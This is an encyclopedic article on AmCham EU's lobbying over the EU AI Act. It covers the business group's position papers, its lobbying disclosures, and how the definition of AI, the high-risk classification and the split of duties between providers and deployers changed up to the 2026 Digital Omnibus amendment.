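# AmCham EU's 2021 position paper on the EU AI Act proposal

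## AmCham EU, its 2021 paper and its lobbying records

The American Chamber of Commerce to the European Union (AmCham EU) is a Brussels association that lobbies EU institutions for American companies with business in Europe. In July 2021 it published a position paper on the AI Act proposal (COM(2021) 206), the draft regulation on artificial intelligence that the European Commission had presented on 21 April. AmCham EU had welcomed the plan for a law on AI but wanted parts of the draft changed. It continued to argue its position in further papers while the EU's institutions negotiated, and in 2024 the draft became law as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the AI Act. An amendment to the Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has been in force since 27 July 2026.

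### The AI Act proposal and its path into law

The proposal sorted uses of AI by the risk they carry. It would have banned a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities. For chatbots and deepfakes, it would have required telling people that they were dealing with a machine or with artificial images. The Commission proposed no new obligations for most other AI.

Nearly all of the proposal's obligations concerned high-risk AI systems. A system could be classed as high-risk because it was a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device or a lift, or because it served a use listed in Annex III of the proposal, such as screening job applicants, scoring people's creditworthiness or deciding who receives welfare benefits. The classification depended on the system's intended purpose, meaning the use for which its provider offered it. The provider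 is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name.

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider would have had to run a risk-management process, check the quality of the training data, write technical documentation, build in automatic logging and a means of human oversight, and reach a suitable level of accuracy and security. The system would then have needed a conformity assessment to check that it met these requirements. For most Annex III uses, providers could do this check themselves. The organisation that used the system in its own work (the "user" in the proposal, the "deployer" in the final Act) had fewer duties: following the provider's instructions, monitoring the system's performance, keeping the logs and reporting serious incidents.

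The Commission took this structure from the New Legislative Framework, a model in EU product-safety law that covers toys, machinery and many other products. Legislators write the essential requirements in broad terms, and European standards bodies turn them into detailed technical standards. A manufacturer who follows those standards is presumed to comply with the requirements. The manufacturer puts the CE mark on the product and is responsible for it. This system works best for finished products that change little after they leave the factory, and companies don't sell most business software that way.

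The Commission took feedback on the proposal until 6 August 2021 and received 304 submissions, according to a law firm's outline on JD Supra. The text then went to the Council and the European Parliament. National governments in the Council had until 26 October 2021 to comment on the first 29 articles, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a working paper with Denmark's remarks. The Council agreed its negotiating position, known as a general approach, in December 2022. In Parliament, the committees for the internal market and for civil liberties shared the file, and Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache were the lead negotiators. The committees' report is dated 22 May 2023 and the full Parliament voted on 14 June 2023, according to Parltrack, a site that follows parliamentary files. Parliament, Council and Commission then negotiated the text in closed talks,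 known as a trilogue, and reached political agreement on 8 December 2023. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with its duties due to apply in stages. In November 2025, before the main rules for high-risk systems had started to apply, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI.

### Whom AmCham EU represents

AmCham EU ended 2025 with a record 169 member companies, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Technology firms are only part of the membership. In 2022, DeSmog, a news site that investigates lobbying on climate policy, found ExxonMobil, Dow, Lockheed Martin, Philip Morris and the pesticide maker Syngenta on the member list. Liam Benham of Boeing was the chair in June 2026. AmCham EU is separate from the US Chamber of Commerce in Washington, which accredits it and lobbies in Brussels under its own registration.

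AmCham EU has long had a reputation for being good at lobbying. DeSmog cites a 1996 article in which the political scientist Maria Green Cowles credited AmCham EU, then called the EU Committee, with bringing American-style lobbying to Brussels. It also cites a 2021 analysis by Marcel Hanegraaff and Arlo Poletti, who ranked AmCham EU eighth among corporate lobby organisations by activity between 2014 and 2019.

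Member companies work out AmCham EU's positions in committees. The Digital Economy Committee handles AI, and employees of member firms hold its posts. Jens-Henrik Jeppesen signed *Regulating artificial intelligence to promote innovation* (2022), an article on AmCham EU's site, as the committee's "issue lead" for AI and gave his employer as Workday, an American company that sells personnel and finance software to other companies. Marco Moragón, also of Workday, chaired the committee in November 2026, according to news items posted beside AmCham EU's *AI Act* (2022), a web page for one of its position papers. According to another item there, a delegation from the committee went to Strasbourg on 24 and 25 November 2026 to talk to members of the European Parliament (MEPs) and their staff about the Digital Omnibus, a proposed law on cloud computing and AI, and the revision of the Cybersecurity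 Act.

Workday had a direct stake in the AI Act proposal. Annex III lists recruitment software, and Workday would have to share the duties with its customers, who as employers would be the "users". The arguments in AmCham EU's AI papers reflect the situation of a firm that sells configurable software to other businesses more than that of a firm that builds AI into machines. Still, it would be a stretch to conclude that AmCham EU's position was simply Workday's, because the association has to find wording that an oil company and an aircraft maker can also support, and its AI Act paper of November 2022 names no authors.

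### The 2021 paper and the papers around it

AmCham EU commented on AI regulation before the Commission proposed the AI Act. In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper, a discussion document on how it might regulate AI. AmCham EU filled in the online survey and, in June, submitted its *Supporting document to the consultation on the White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which allowed members to give a more detailed view. When the Commission published a short roadmap for the coming law, AmCham EU (2020) replied on 10 September that it had "long called for a risk-based approach". It added that new legislation should deal only with problems that existing law did not cover, and that any assessment of risk had to take account of context.

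The proposal gave AmCham EU much of this. On the day the Commission published it, AmCham EU responded with a brief, friendly statement, *EU proposes first-ever legal framework on Artificial Intelligence* (2021). It welcomed the risk-based approach, repeated that regulation should address specific uses and concentrate on high-risk ones, and called for a transatlantic discussion leading to a harmonised international approach. It also said that member companies would now take time to study the text. The position paper followed about three months later, in July 2021, while the Commission's feedback period was still open.

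The text of that paper does not appear in searches, so its contents have to be inferred from what AmCham EU published afterwards. The best guide is Jeppesen's article of 17 March 2022, published eight months after the paper, which referred readers to "our position paper on AI Act" for more detail.

Jeppesen called the proposal "carefully crafted, well thought-out and comprehensive", and he particularly wanted to keep its sorting of uses by risk and its provision for self-assessment. He defended self-assessment on the grounds that companies providing software over the internet release improvements all the time. If an outside body had to approve each update, he argued, products would reach customers later and the assessment bodies would have more cases than they could handle.

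Jeppesen's first two requests concerned scope. He said the definition of AI included "software and tools not normally associated with AI", and he wanted the high-risk class to exclude uses that posed no material risk. He also objected to the product-safety model itself. He thought it suited AI inside cars, robots and connected devices, but much standalone software mainly raises concerns about fundamental rights rather than physical safety. For software that is constantly revised, he preferred rules about the process of developing and using it. He also thought the model did not fit how businesses buy AI. It treats an AI system like a machine that a provider delivers finished, with instructions, and so places nearly all the obligations on the provider. In many business sales, the customer adapts the system and decides how it interacts with the customer's own data. Jeppesen wanted the division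 of responsibilities to reflect this.

Most of these themes were probably in the July 2021 paper, since Jeppesen was writing as AmCham EU's lead on AI and pointed to the paper as the fuller statement. The exact wording is less certain, and the next document in the series shows how much it could change.

That document, AmCham EU's *AI Act updated position* (2022), appeared in late November 2022. In it AmCham EU confirmed that it had published a first paper in July 2021 and had afterwards drawn up a set of key amendments. It then made six requests:

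- a clear definition of AI in line with that of the OECD, the club of mostly rich countries that had already agreed one;
- no obligations for general-purpose AI tools that have no particular intended purpose;
- a narrower high-risk class;
- requirements for high-risk systems flexible enough to fit very different products and to leave room for European standards;
- a more balanced split of obligations between providers and users, including by contract;
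- no compulsory outside assessment for the uses in Annex III.

Four of these continue themes from Jeppesen's article: the definition, the high-risk class, the split of obligations and self-assessment. The request on general-purpose AI cannot date from July 2021 in this form, because the proposal did not mention the concept. AmCham EU was responding to a text that France circulated in May 2022, while it held the Council's rotating presidency, and to amendments by MEPs. Jeppesen had praised the proposal's use of self-assessment in March 2022, but by November AmCham EU was defending it against MEPs who wanted outside assessment for every Annex III use.

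In the November paper, AmCham EU also dropped its general complaint about the product-safety model and described the requirements for high-risk systems as "on the whole sensible", if in places too detailed or unrealistic. This may have been because, nineteen months into the negotiation, neither Council nor Parliament was about to abandon the model. Neither document clearly makes a separate request for international standards. In March 2022 Jeppesen wrote of OECD and G7 work as a basis for global standards, and mentioned AmCham EU's recommendations to the EU–US Trade and Technology Council. In November the only international text that AmCham EU asked the EU to copy was the OECD definition.

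The November paper seems to have been aimed at Parliament. The Council adopted its general approach little more than a week later, and AmCham EU was already praising the Czech presidency's latest drafts on the definition. Parliament's committees would not report for another half a year, and in several of the recommendations AmCham EU asks MEPs to follow the Council or return to the Commission's text.

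In July 2023, a month after Parliament's vote, AmCham EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) listed its priorities for the trilogue as a tight high-risk definition, no overlap with other laws, and predictable enforcement that was consistent across countries. AmCham EU's *Balancing the AI Act* (2023), its response to the political agreement, was noticeably less enthusiastic than its welcome in 2021. It called the deal a milestone but warned that "key issues" remained for the technical meetings that would finish the text.

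After the Act became law, AmCham EU turned to how the Commission would implement it. In its response to the Commission's consultation on the Apply AI strategy, a plan to spread the use of AI in business and government, AmCham EU warned that poor implementation of the Act could hold back innovation and growth. It also joined other business groups in a statement on the compliance deadlines for high-risk systems, *Industry calls for ambitious and simplified implementation of the AI Act*. It then wrote a long paper, dated 3 July 2025, on the coming simplification of digital law. The Brussels news service Agence Europe reported on the paper in *AmCham EU urges Commission to propose ‘omnibus’ digital simplification text*. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus that November.

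### What the lobbying records show

AmCham EU is registered under number 5265780509-97 in the EU's Transparency Register, a public database in which lobby groups declare their budgets, staff and subjects. *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), a ranking by the German group LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory, puts AmCham EU's declared annual spending on EU lobbying at €1.5 million. Both groups campaign for stricter lobbying rules, and their commentary on the figures is openly partisan, but the figures are the lobbyists' own declarations as of 11 May 2026. Registrants declare a range and the ranking uses the bottom of it, so AmCham EU reported spending at least €1.5 million.

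This is a middling sum by Brussels standards. The ranking covers 173 companies and associations that each declare at least €1 million. Together they declare €381.75 million, of which AmCham EU accounts for about 0.4 percent. The US Chamber of Commerce declares €3 million and BusinessEurope, the largest general business lobby, at least €6 million. Individual technology companies spend far more, with Meta declaring over €10 million, Amazon €9 million, Apple €8 million and Microsoft €7 million. Amazon and Microsoft both sponsored AmCham EU's gala in June 2026, so companies close to the association can also make the same arguments through their own, better-funded lobbying.

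The €1.5 million covers all of AmCham EU's lobbying, including on farming, chemicals and trade, and the register does not break the sum down by law. The figure is also for a recent year, so it does not show what AmCham EU spent in 2021.

The reliability of such numbers is debatable. Registration is legally voluntary, although there are incentives to sign up, and there are no fines for false entries. The two campaign groups that run LobbyFacts, the database used for the ranking, warn users that almost all of its data is self-declared and not necessarily verified. LobbyControl gives examples of entries that look too low. The food company Danone declares a Brussels office, at least 2.5 full-time lobbyists and several association memberships on a budget below €100,000. The European Biogas Association declares a total budget below €100,000 but, in the same entry, payments of €156,000 to outside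 lobbyists.

After the campaigners complained in 2025, the register's secretariat found that nine corporate lobbies had substantially under-reported their spending. Nestlé alone added €850,000. But most of the roughly €47.7 million in corrections lowered the declared total. Reductions accounted for €23.1 million and removed entries for €22.2 million, while additions came to only €2.45 million. LobbyControl itself removed 16 of 189 entries from the 2026 ranking because their budgets seemed implausibly high. The complaint shows that the register contains large errors, but it is weaker evidence that companies as a whole hide what they spend.

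LobbyControl suspects that trade associations declare only a fraction of what they spend on influence, because they don't count studies, events and advice to members as lobbying, even though the register's definition is broad enough to include indirect work. AmCham EU is not among the suspect cases LobbyControl describes, but this more general doubt applies to it. It runs conferences, dinners and an annual gala at which officials and politicians speak, and it is unclear from its declared total how much of their cost is included.

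Meetings are a more direct trace of lobbying than money, and the available lists connect AmCham EU to the AI Act only loosely. In February 2025 Olivier Hoedeman (2025), of Corporate Europe Observatory, asked the Commission for the minutes of six meetings with AmCham EU that it had disclosed online:

| Date | Met with | Declared subject |
|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2024 | Cabinet of Commissioner Dombrovskis | Simplification |
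| 22 January 2025 | Secretariat-General | Simplification |
| 28 January 2025 | Cabinet of Commissioner Roswall | Priorities of the Commission |
| 3 February 2025 | Cabinet of Commissioner Dombrovskis | Simplification policy, EU–US relations |
| 4 February 2025 | Cabinet of High Representative Kallas | EU–US relations |
| 17 February 2025 | Cabinet of Executive Vice-President Séjourné | Transatlantic economic cooperation, business environment |

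None of the six has the AI Act as its subject, and all took place after it became law. Three concerned simplification, the programme that later produced the Digital Omnibus, but that heading is broad enough to cover almost any EU rule.

AmCham EU had 101 meetings with MEPs between President Trump's return to office in January 2025 and the spring of 2026, according to *5 things to know about U.S. lobbying in Brussels* (Dalla Vecchia and Di Sario, 2026), which used data from the firm MEP Analytics. Google, Apple, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together had 458. These totals are not broken down by law, and they too begin after the AI Act negotiations had ended.

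The disclosure rules were narrower from 2021 to 2023, while the AI Act was under negotiation, than they are now. The Commission's published record of meetings with lobbyists covered only about 400 top officials until early 2025, when the Commission extended it to around 1,500 (Euronews, 2025). During the negotiations, a lobbyist could therefore meet officials below the top level without leaving any public entry. In Parliament, only slightly over half of MEPs log their meetings in a way that allows a match with the register, and the same organisation can appear under several names, according to Transparency International EU's *Who really has the EU's ear* (2026). AmCham EU is also easy to misidentify. For example, the subheading of Dalla Vecchia and Di Sario's article calls it the "U.S. Chamber of Commerce", a different registrant with twice the budget. These lists mostly exclude the national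 governments that negotiate in the Council, whose text under the Czech presidency AmCham EU singled out for praise in November 2022.

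## The definition of AI and the high-risk class

Apart from its chapter on general-purpose AI models, the AI Act applies only to AI systems, so the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1) determines which software the other rules can cover. The 2021 proposal's definition, quoted in the think-tank report *More Than Meets the AI* (Center for Data Innovation, 2021), set two conditions. The software had to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people had set, and its developers had to have used at least one technique listed in Annex I. The list covered machine learning; logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems; and "statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, search and optimization methods".

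The third group probably explains most of AmCham EU's complaint that the definition covered ordinary software. A regression that an analyst runs in a spreadsheet is a statistical approach, and a delivery route planner uses search and optimisation. Businesses have used both for decades without calling them AI. The condition about outputs would have excluded little, since a sales forecast is a prediction and a route is a recommendation. In November 2022 AmCham EU argued that a broad and vague definition would work against the law's aims, and worried that amendments from MEPs would widen it further.

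The broad definition would have done limited harm. A route planner that counted as AI would still have had no high-risk duties, because route planning is not a high-risk use. The definition mattered for software with a use listed in Annex III, because very simple programs would have faced the same requirements as sophisticated ones. For example, Annex III includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, and banks have long scored borrowers with simple arithmetic.

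### A loan scorecard under each definition

Suppose a bank gives each applicant points for income, years in the same job and missed payments, and lends to those above a threshold. In one version of the program, credit officers choose the points from experience. In the other, the bank marks each of its past loans as repaid or defaulted and uses logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to find the points that best predict default. Once in use, both programs add up points, and they differ only in where the points came from.

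No court has ruled on such a scorecard, and several of the entries below are arguable.

| Text | Wording that changed | Points chosen by officers | Weights fitted to data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal, April 2021 | techniques "listed in Annex I" | Probably AI | AI |
| Czech draft, July 2022 | "machine learning techniques and knowledge-based approaches" | Disputed | Probably AI |
| Council general approach, December 2022 | "elements of autonomy" | Probably not AI | Probably AI |
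| Parliament, June 2023 | "varying levels of autonomy"; no list of techniques | Unclear | AI |
| OECD, November 2023 | "infers", from its input, "how to generate outputs" | Probably not AI | AI |
| AI Act, 2024 | OECD wording, with exclusions in recital 12 | Not AI | AI |
| Commission guidelines, 2025 | Interpretation only | Not AI | Disputed |

Under the proposal, the officers' points could have counted as a very simple expert system because they put expert knowledge into a program. The fitted weights counted as either machine learning or statistics, and the distinction hardly mattered.

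National governments were the first to narrow the definition. Several thought a version from the French presidency was too broad and ambiguous to separate AI from conventional software, according to Agence Europe's *Czech Presidency of EU Council wants to review European Commission's powers*. The Czech presidency responded in July 2022 with a draft that kept the first two groups of techniques and dropped the statistical one. The draft also removed the Commission's power to update the definition through delegated acts, but would still have let it specify the techniques in implementing acts.

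The Council's general approach of December 2022 added that a system must have "elements of autonomy" and infer how to achieve its objectives, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Council of the EU Proposes Amendments to Draft AI Act* (2022) sets out. The Council wanted criteria clear enough to tell AI from simpler software. After this change, a bank could have argued, though weakly, that logistic regression is statistics and therefore outside the definition. The argument is weak because logistic regression is also one of the first methods taught in machine-learning courses.

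The officers' scorecard was a harder case, since knowledge-based approaches were still on the list. In an unofficial paper of October 2022, sent to the Commission and to officials in some EU capitals, the US government supported the Czech changes but warned that the definition still covered "hand-crafted rules-based systems". Euractiv's *The US unofficial position on upcoming EU Artificial Intelligence rules* reported on the paper. AmCham EU was less demanding, and a month later simply urged governments and MEPs to support the Czech approach.

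### The OECD definition and the final text

AmCham EU had asked for both a narrower definition and the OECD's definition, which were different requests. The OECD text of the time, from 2019, described a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, and it listed no techniques. The Commission borrowed much of this wording for its proposal and added Annex I as a further condition. AmCham EU called the Commission's definition broader than the OECD's, but that is doubtful from the wording alone. The officers' scorecard runs on a machine and recommends whom to lend to, so it fits the 2019 text quite well.

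In Parliament's position of June 2023, MEPs dropped the list of techniques and moved closer to the OECD's definition, with "varying levels of autonomy" and "explicit or implicit objectives". Their version of Article 3(1) did not require a system to infer anything. It might have covered the officers' scorecard, if adding up points without human help counted as enough autonomy.

The OECD revised its definition in November 2023, during the trilogue, and the EU's negotiators adopted the new version almost word for word. An AI system now had to infer from its input how to generate outputs, and it could adapt after deployment but did not have to. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) treat inference as the essential condition and explain that inference refers mainly to how developers build a system. The origin of the scorecard's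 points therefore matters, even though the finished programs work alike.

Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, explicitly excludes ordinary software. It keeps out "simpler traditional software systems" and systems that run on "rules defined solely by natural persons". The officers' scorecard is a clear example of the latter. AmCham EU therefore got both things it asked for, but this took the recital as well as the OECD wording.

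AmCham EU did not get the "clear and unambiguous" definition it had asked for. In the guidelines, the European Commission classes programs that follow fixed human rules as basic data processing, outside the Act. But it counts early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI, even though their developers built them by encoding what doctors knew. If the bank's program chained its officers' rules together to reach conclusions, rather than just adding points, it might well be an AI system, even if people wrote every rule.

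The fitted scorecard is an even more awkward case. The Commission counts supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples, as an AI technique, citing fraud detection trained on labelled transactions. A scorecard learns from labelled loans in the same way. Yet in a passage on mathematical optimisation, the Commission mentions "linear or logistic regression methods" among things outside the definition, on the grounds that they do not go beyond basic data processing. It adds that many years of established use may be a sign of this, and few financial tools have been in use longer than the credit scorecard.

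Hogan Lovells' *What is an AI system* takes the passage to exclude systems like linear regression. A narrower reading seems better. The passage is about software that speeds up or approximates an established calculation, and the Commission's examples are weather simulations and the allocation of satellite bandwidth. A scorecard neither speeds up nor approximates an established calculation. The Commission also defines basic data processing as involving no "learning, reasoning or modelling" at any stage, and fitting weights to past loans is learning. The separate exclusion for simple prediction doesn't help the bank much either, because the Commission's examples are programs that just forecast an average.

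The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties objected as soon as the Commission released them in February 2025, in a statement titled *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*. The 2026 amendment did not change Article 3(1).

### Who else wanted a narrower definition, and the case for a broad one

Other associations also objected to the definition. BusinessEurope's *The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act)* (2021) called it too broad and recommended one from the Commission's own expert group, which centred on intelligent behaviour and some degree of autonomy. DOT Europe (2021), whose 21 members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, wanted to exclude "purely statistical or linear programming systems". That would have given a bank a strong argument for excluding even the fitted scorecard,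 so this request went further than anything in AmCham EU's published papers. DIGITALEUROPE (2021), another technology association, also found the definition too broad, as did national AI associations from seven countries in the European AI Forum's *Feedback to the European Commission's regulation proposal on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021).

The argument for a broad definition is that the harm to a person doesn't depend on the technique used. An applicant who loses points for living in a poor district suffers the same harm whether an officer chose the penalty or a regression produced it. If the law covers only some techniques, a bank can escape it by going back to rules written by hand, and the applicant loses the protection of documentation, logging and human oversight. Consumer groups wanted wide coverage for similar reasons. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argued in July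 2023 that generative AI should have rules of its own and "not only be regulated when used in a high-risk context", according to Mangin in *AI Act, BEUC wants European Parliament's approach to prevail in interinstitutional negotiations*.

Those who prefer a narrow definition can answer that data-protection and discrimination law already apply to both scorecards, and that fitted systems pose a special danger because their weights may reflect patterns that nobody chose or noticed. The second point is a good reason to single out models with millions of weights, but it is much less persuasive for a scorecard with ten, which an auditor can read as easily as the officers' list. The consumer side has the stronger argument for simple systems like these, because the technique is a poor guide to their risk.

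### Which listed uses count as high-risk

The proposal would have classed an AI system that assesses creditworthiness as high-risk because Annex III listed that use, even if the system played only a minor part in the decision. AmCham EU found Annex III "very general and vague", and predicted that it would lead companies to avoid AI where it posed little risk and leave authorities with too many systems to supervise.

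AmCham EU proposed that a system be considered high-risk only if it met two conditions. The system had to make decisions or take actions autonomously, or significantly determine or influence them. Those decisions or actions also had to involve "actual risks" to fundamental rights, health or safety. AmCham EU wanted this wording in both Article 6(3) and Annex III. A year earlier, BusinessEurope had asked for something close to the second condition when it called for distinctions based on the actual risk of each application.

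The Council was already working on a filter. In the Czech draft of July 2022, classification depended partly on whether a system's output was "purely accessory" to the human decision and on how immediate its effect was. The presidency drew on the Commission's expert group and on an OECD framework for classifying AI. The Council kept the filter in its general approach. It also removed deepfake detection and crime analytics by the police from the high-risk list and added critical digital infrastructure and health insurance, according to ETCentric's *European Council Weighs in on the Artificial Intelligence Act*.

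The US government supported the extra layer but wanted to go further. It proposed assessing each use individually, based on the sources of threat and the likelihood and significance of harm. It also proposed letting companies appeal if they thought their systems were misclassified.

Under Parliament's June 2023 position, a listed system would be high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm. A provider who thought its system did not would have to notify the authorities, who would then have three months to object. BEUC backed Parliament on most of the Act, including the list of high-risk uses, but wanted the negotiators to return to the Commission's automatic classification of listed systems.

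The final Article 6(3) combines these ideas. A listed system escapes the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". To use the exemption, the provider must show that the system is intended for at least one of four things:

- a narrow procedural task;
- improving the result of work that a person has already completed;
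- detecting patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- preparing for an assessment that Annex III covers.

None of these is available if the system profiles people. Profiling, a term from EU data-protection law, means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their economic situation, reliability or performance at work.

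The differences show up when a bank uses its fitted scorecard in different ways.

| Use of the scorecard | AmCham EU's test | Council's test | Final Article 6(3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score alone decides | High-risk, if refusal carries actual risk | High-risk | High-risk |
| A loan officer weighs the score with other papers | Depends on how much the score counts | Probably high-risk | High-risk |
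| The bank re-scores past applicants to check its officers' consistency | Probably not high-risk | Probably not high-risk | High-risk, because it is profiling |

The middle case matters most, because companies that sell decision software commonly say that a person makes the final choice. Under AmCham EU's test, a bank could have argued that its officers gave the score little weight, whereas the Council's test would have required it to show that the score was purely accessory, which is much harder. That argument would not help the bank under the final Act, because scoring an applicant's reliability is profiling however the officer uses the score.

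AmCham EU got roughly half of what it wanted. The Act accepts the principle that being listed should not by itself make a system high-risk, and its phrase "materially influencing" is close to AmCham EU's "significantly determines or influences". But AmCham EU wanted a system to stay out of the class until it met both criteria, whereas the Act includes a listed system unless the provider can justify an exemption. The profiling rule removes much of the remaining benefit for recruitment software as well as for lending, because a program that ranks job applicants is evaluating people. For a firm like Workday, the exemption is likely to help more with peripheral hiring tools than with ranking applicants.

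The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026, confirm that the high-risk class includes credit-scoring models for consumer loans and mortgages, according to Mondaq's *High Risk AI in Financial Services*. This suggests that the Commission expects at least some fitted scorecards to be AI, but does not prove it, because the guidelines require a system to meet Article 3(1) first and refer readers back to the 2025 guidelines. Models that banks use to calculate risk weights for their loan portfolios, which help set how much capital they must hold, are typically outside the class, as DLA Piper (2026) notes, unless the bank uses the same system to score individual borrowers.

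### The 2026 amendment and the duty to register

The Digital Omnibus on AI narrowed the high-risk class for products but not for the uses in Annex III, such as scoring loan applicants. AI that only assists users, improves performance or checks quality no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

The dispute over Annex III was about transparency. Under the 2024 Act, a provider that relies on the Article 6(3) exemption must document its reasoning and enter the system in an EU database. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to end the registration duty. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for Parliament, reports that the telecoms associations Connect Europe and GSMA supported the change. BEUC, the European doctors' committee, the EU's data-protection authorities and a group of civil-society organisations opposed it. The European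 Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU institutions, thought that a provider's decision to exempt itself should not remain purely internal. Without registration, outsiders would have had little chance of learning about such a decision, let alone challenging it.

Parliament and Council kept the duty to register, which remains in Article 6(4) of the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They instead reduced the information that providers must enter, which the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) presents as a way to cut compliance costs. A company whose software only checks that loan applications are complete may therefore have a shorter form to fill in, but it must still register the system if it relies on the exemption.

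## Who carries the obligations: providers, deployers and general-purpose AI

The European Commission's proposal, *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021), made the provider responsible in nearly all cases for testing a high-risk system, documenting it and answering to the authorities. Article 16 required the provider to meet the technical requirements, ensure the system underwent a conformity assessment, run a quality-management system, register the AI system and correct any faults. Other articles required the provider to monitor the system after the sale and report serious incidents.

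Article 29 gave users a much shorter list of obligations. They had to follow the instructions, keep logs and, to the extent that they controlled the input data, ensure that it was relevant to the system's purpose. The input data duty was the Commission's main allowance for customers who supply a system with their own data.

Article 28 set out when the provider's duties moved to someone else. A user, importer or distributor became the provider if it sold a high-risk system under its own name, changed the system's intended purpose or modified it substantially. In the last two cases, the original provider no longer had those duties. If an employer kept adjusting its recruitment software, it had only a user's duties, and the vendor remained responsible for the altered system, until a change counted as substantial. The employer then took on all the provider's duties at once.

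### AmCham EU's case for dividing the duties

Jeppesen complained in March 2022 that business customers often configure a system and control its data. By November AmCham EU had turned this into a proposal that each duty go to whichever company had "the ability to abide by the obligation" at the relevant point in the system's life, and that providers and users be able to divide duties by contract. It argued that a provider selling to other businesses may be unable to see how a customer has set up the system or how well it performs, so users should share accountability for keeping it compliant.

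In AmCham EU's examples, providers would have to give clear instructions on using the system and managing its data, and users would have to follow them. The proposal already required most of this. AmCham EU's request about contracts went much further, because it would have let companies divide duties differently from the law.

DIGITALEUROPE (2021) had made the same case in more detail in August 2021. It argued that a provider cannot foresee every use of its system or know what data a customer will later use to retrain it, and that the user is often the better judge of whether data are representative. It thought Article 28 was inadequate for complex supply chains, and it too wanted companies to be free to allocate responsibilities by contract.

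Belgium had doubts about this. In its October 2021 comments on the proposal (Council of the EU, *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)*, 2021), it asked who would be responsible for reducing risks and repairing damage, and whether companies could settle this in their contracts. It warned that users might then end up with all the responsibilities.

Belgium's worry seems well founded. Ability to comply is a sensible test for legislators dividing duties, but contracts tend to follow bargaining power. A large software company sells to small employers on standard terms that they have little chance of changing. A bank buying from a start-up might push duties onto the start-up. The rejected job applicant has no say in either contract, and an authority investigating the applicant's complaint would have to read the contract to find out which company was responsible.

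### What companies can settle by contract

The Council wanted to give companies more freedom to allocate duties by contract, while Parliament wanted to limit what contracts could do. The Council's general approach added an exception for companies that put their own name on someone else's high-risk system, which would become the provider "without prejudice to contractual arrangements" that allocated the duties otherwise. MEPs wanted unfair terms to have no effect if a larger company had imposed them on a small business supplying or buying parts of a high-risk system. They also wanted to stop companies from passing the Act's fines on to one another by contract, and to have suppliers agree in writing what information and help they would give the provider.

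The final Article 25 contains the Council's exception and Parliament's written agreements, but neither of Parliament's limits on contract terms. In the version in force since July 2026, contracts matter in two situations, according to the European Commission's *Article 25*.

Under the paper's proposal, a reseller that puts its name on a high-risk system could agree with the original maker that the maker keeps the provider's duties. The wording does not make clear whether authorities would have to respect such an agreement, or whether it would only decide which company bears the cost.

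The Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its parts to set out in writing what information, technical access and other help the provider will receive. They can settle the details, but the help must be enough for the provider to comply fully with the Act. The Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these contracts.

Elsewhere, contracts cannot change who carries the obligations. A company that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one, becomes the provider regardless of its contract. A contract also cannot transfer a vendor's Article 16 duties to an employer, or the employer's own duties to the vendor. The two can still agree to divide the practical work, for example by having the vendor store the employer's logs, and can agree that one will compensate the other for losses, within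 the limits of national law. AmCham EU therefore got freedom of contract in some peripheral cases, but not between the provider and the deployer, where it had asked for it.

### Longer duties for deployers

The Act did give users, now called deployers, more to do. The European Commission's *Article 26* lists several duties that were missing from the proposal or weaker there:

- Deployers must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.
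- Input data under their control must be sufficiently representative as well as relevant.
- They must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.
- Employers must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk system at work.
- Deployers must tell people when an Annex III system makes decisions about them or helps to make them.

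MEPs had wanted employers to consult workers' representatives with a view to reaching an agreement, but the final duty is only to inform them.

AmCham EU wanted users to carry more obligations so that providers would carry fewer. Users did take on more, but the list of provider obligations did not get shorter. Most of the added duties protect workers and applicants and do little to relieve vendors. The duty on representative data comes closest to what AmCham EU wanted, because it makes the employer responsible for records that the vendor may never see.

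Parliament also proposed that nearly every deployer of a high-risk system carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. The final Article 27 is much narrower. It covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. Before first using the system, they must describe how they will use it, whom it will affect, what harm it could do, how people will oversee it and what will happen if something goes wrong. They must then notify the market surveillance authority. A private company that uses AI to fill its own vacancies is normally exempt.

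The Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, did not change Article 26 but made Article 27 easier to comply with. Deployers can now refer to their data-protection assessment instead of repeating it, and the AI Office must produce a questionnaire for them. More importantly, it postponed all these duties until 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses such as recruitment, sixteen months later than planned, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

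### General-purpose AI before the trilogue

General-purpose AI did not fit the proposal, because the main duties depended on a system's intended purpose. A language model that can draft letters, write code and sort CVs has no single intended purpose.

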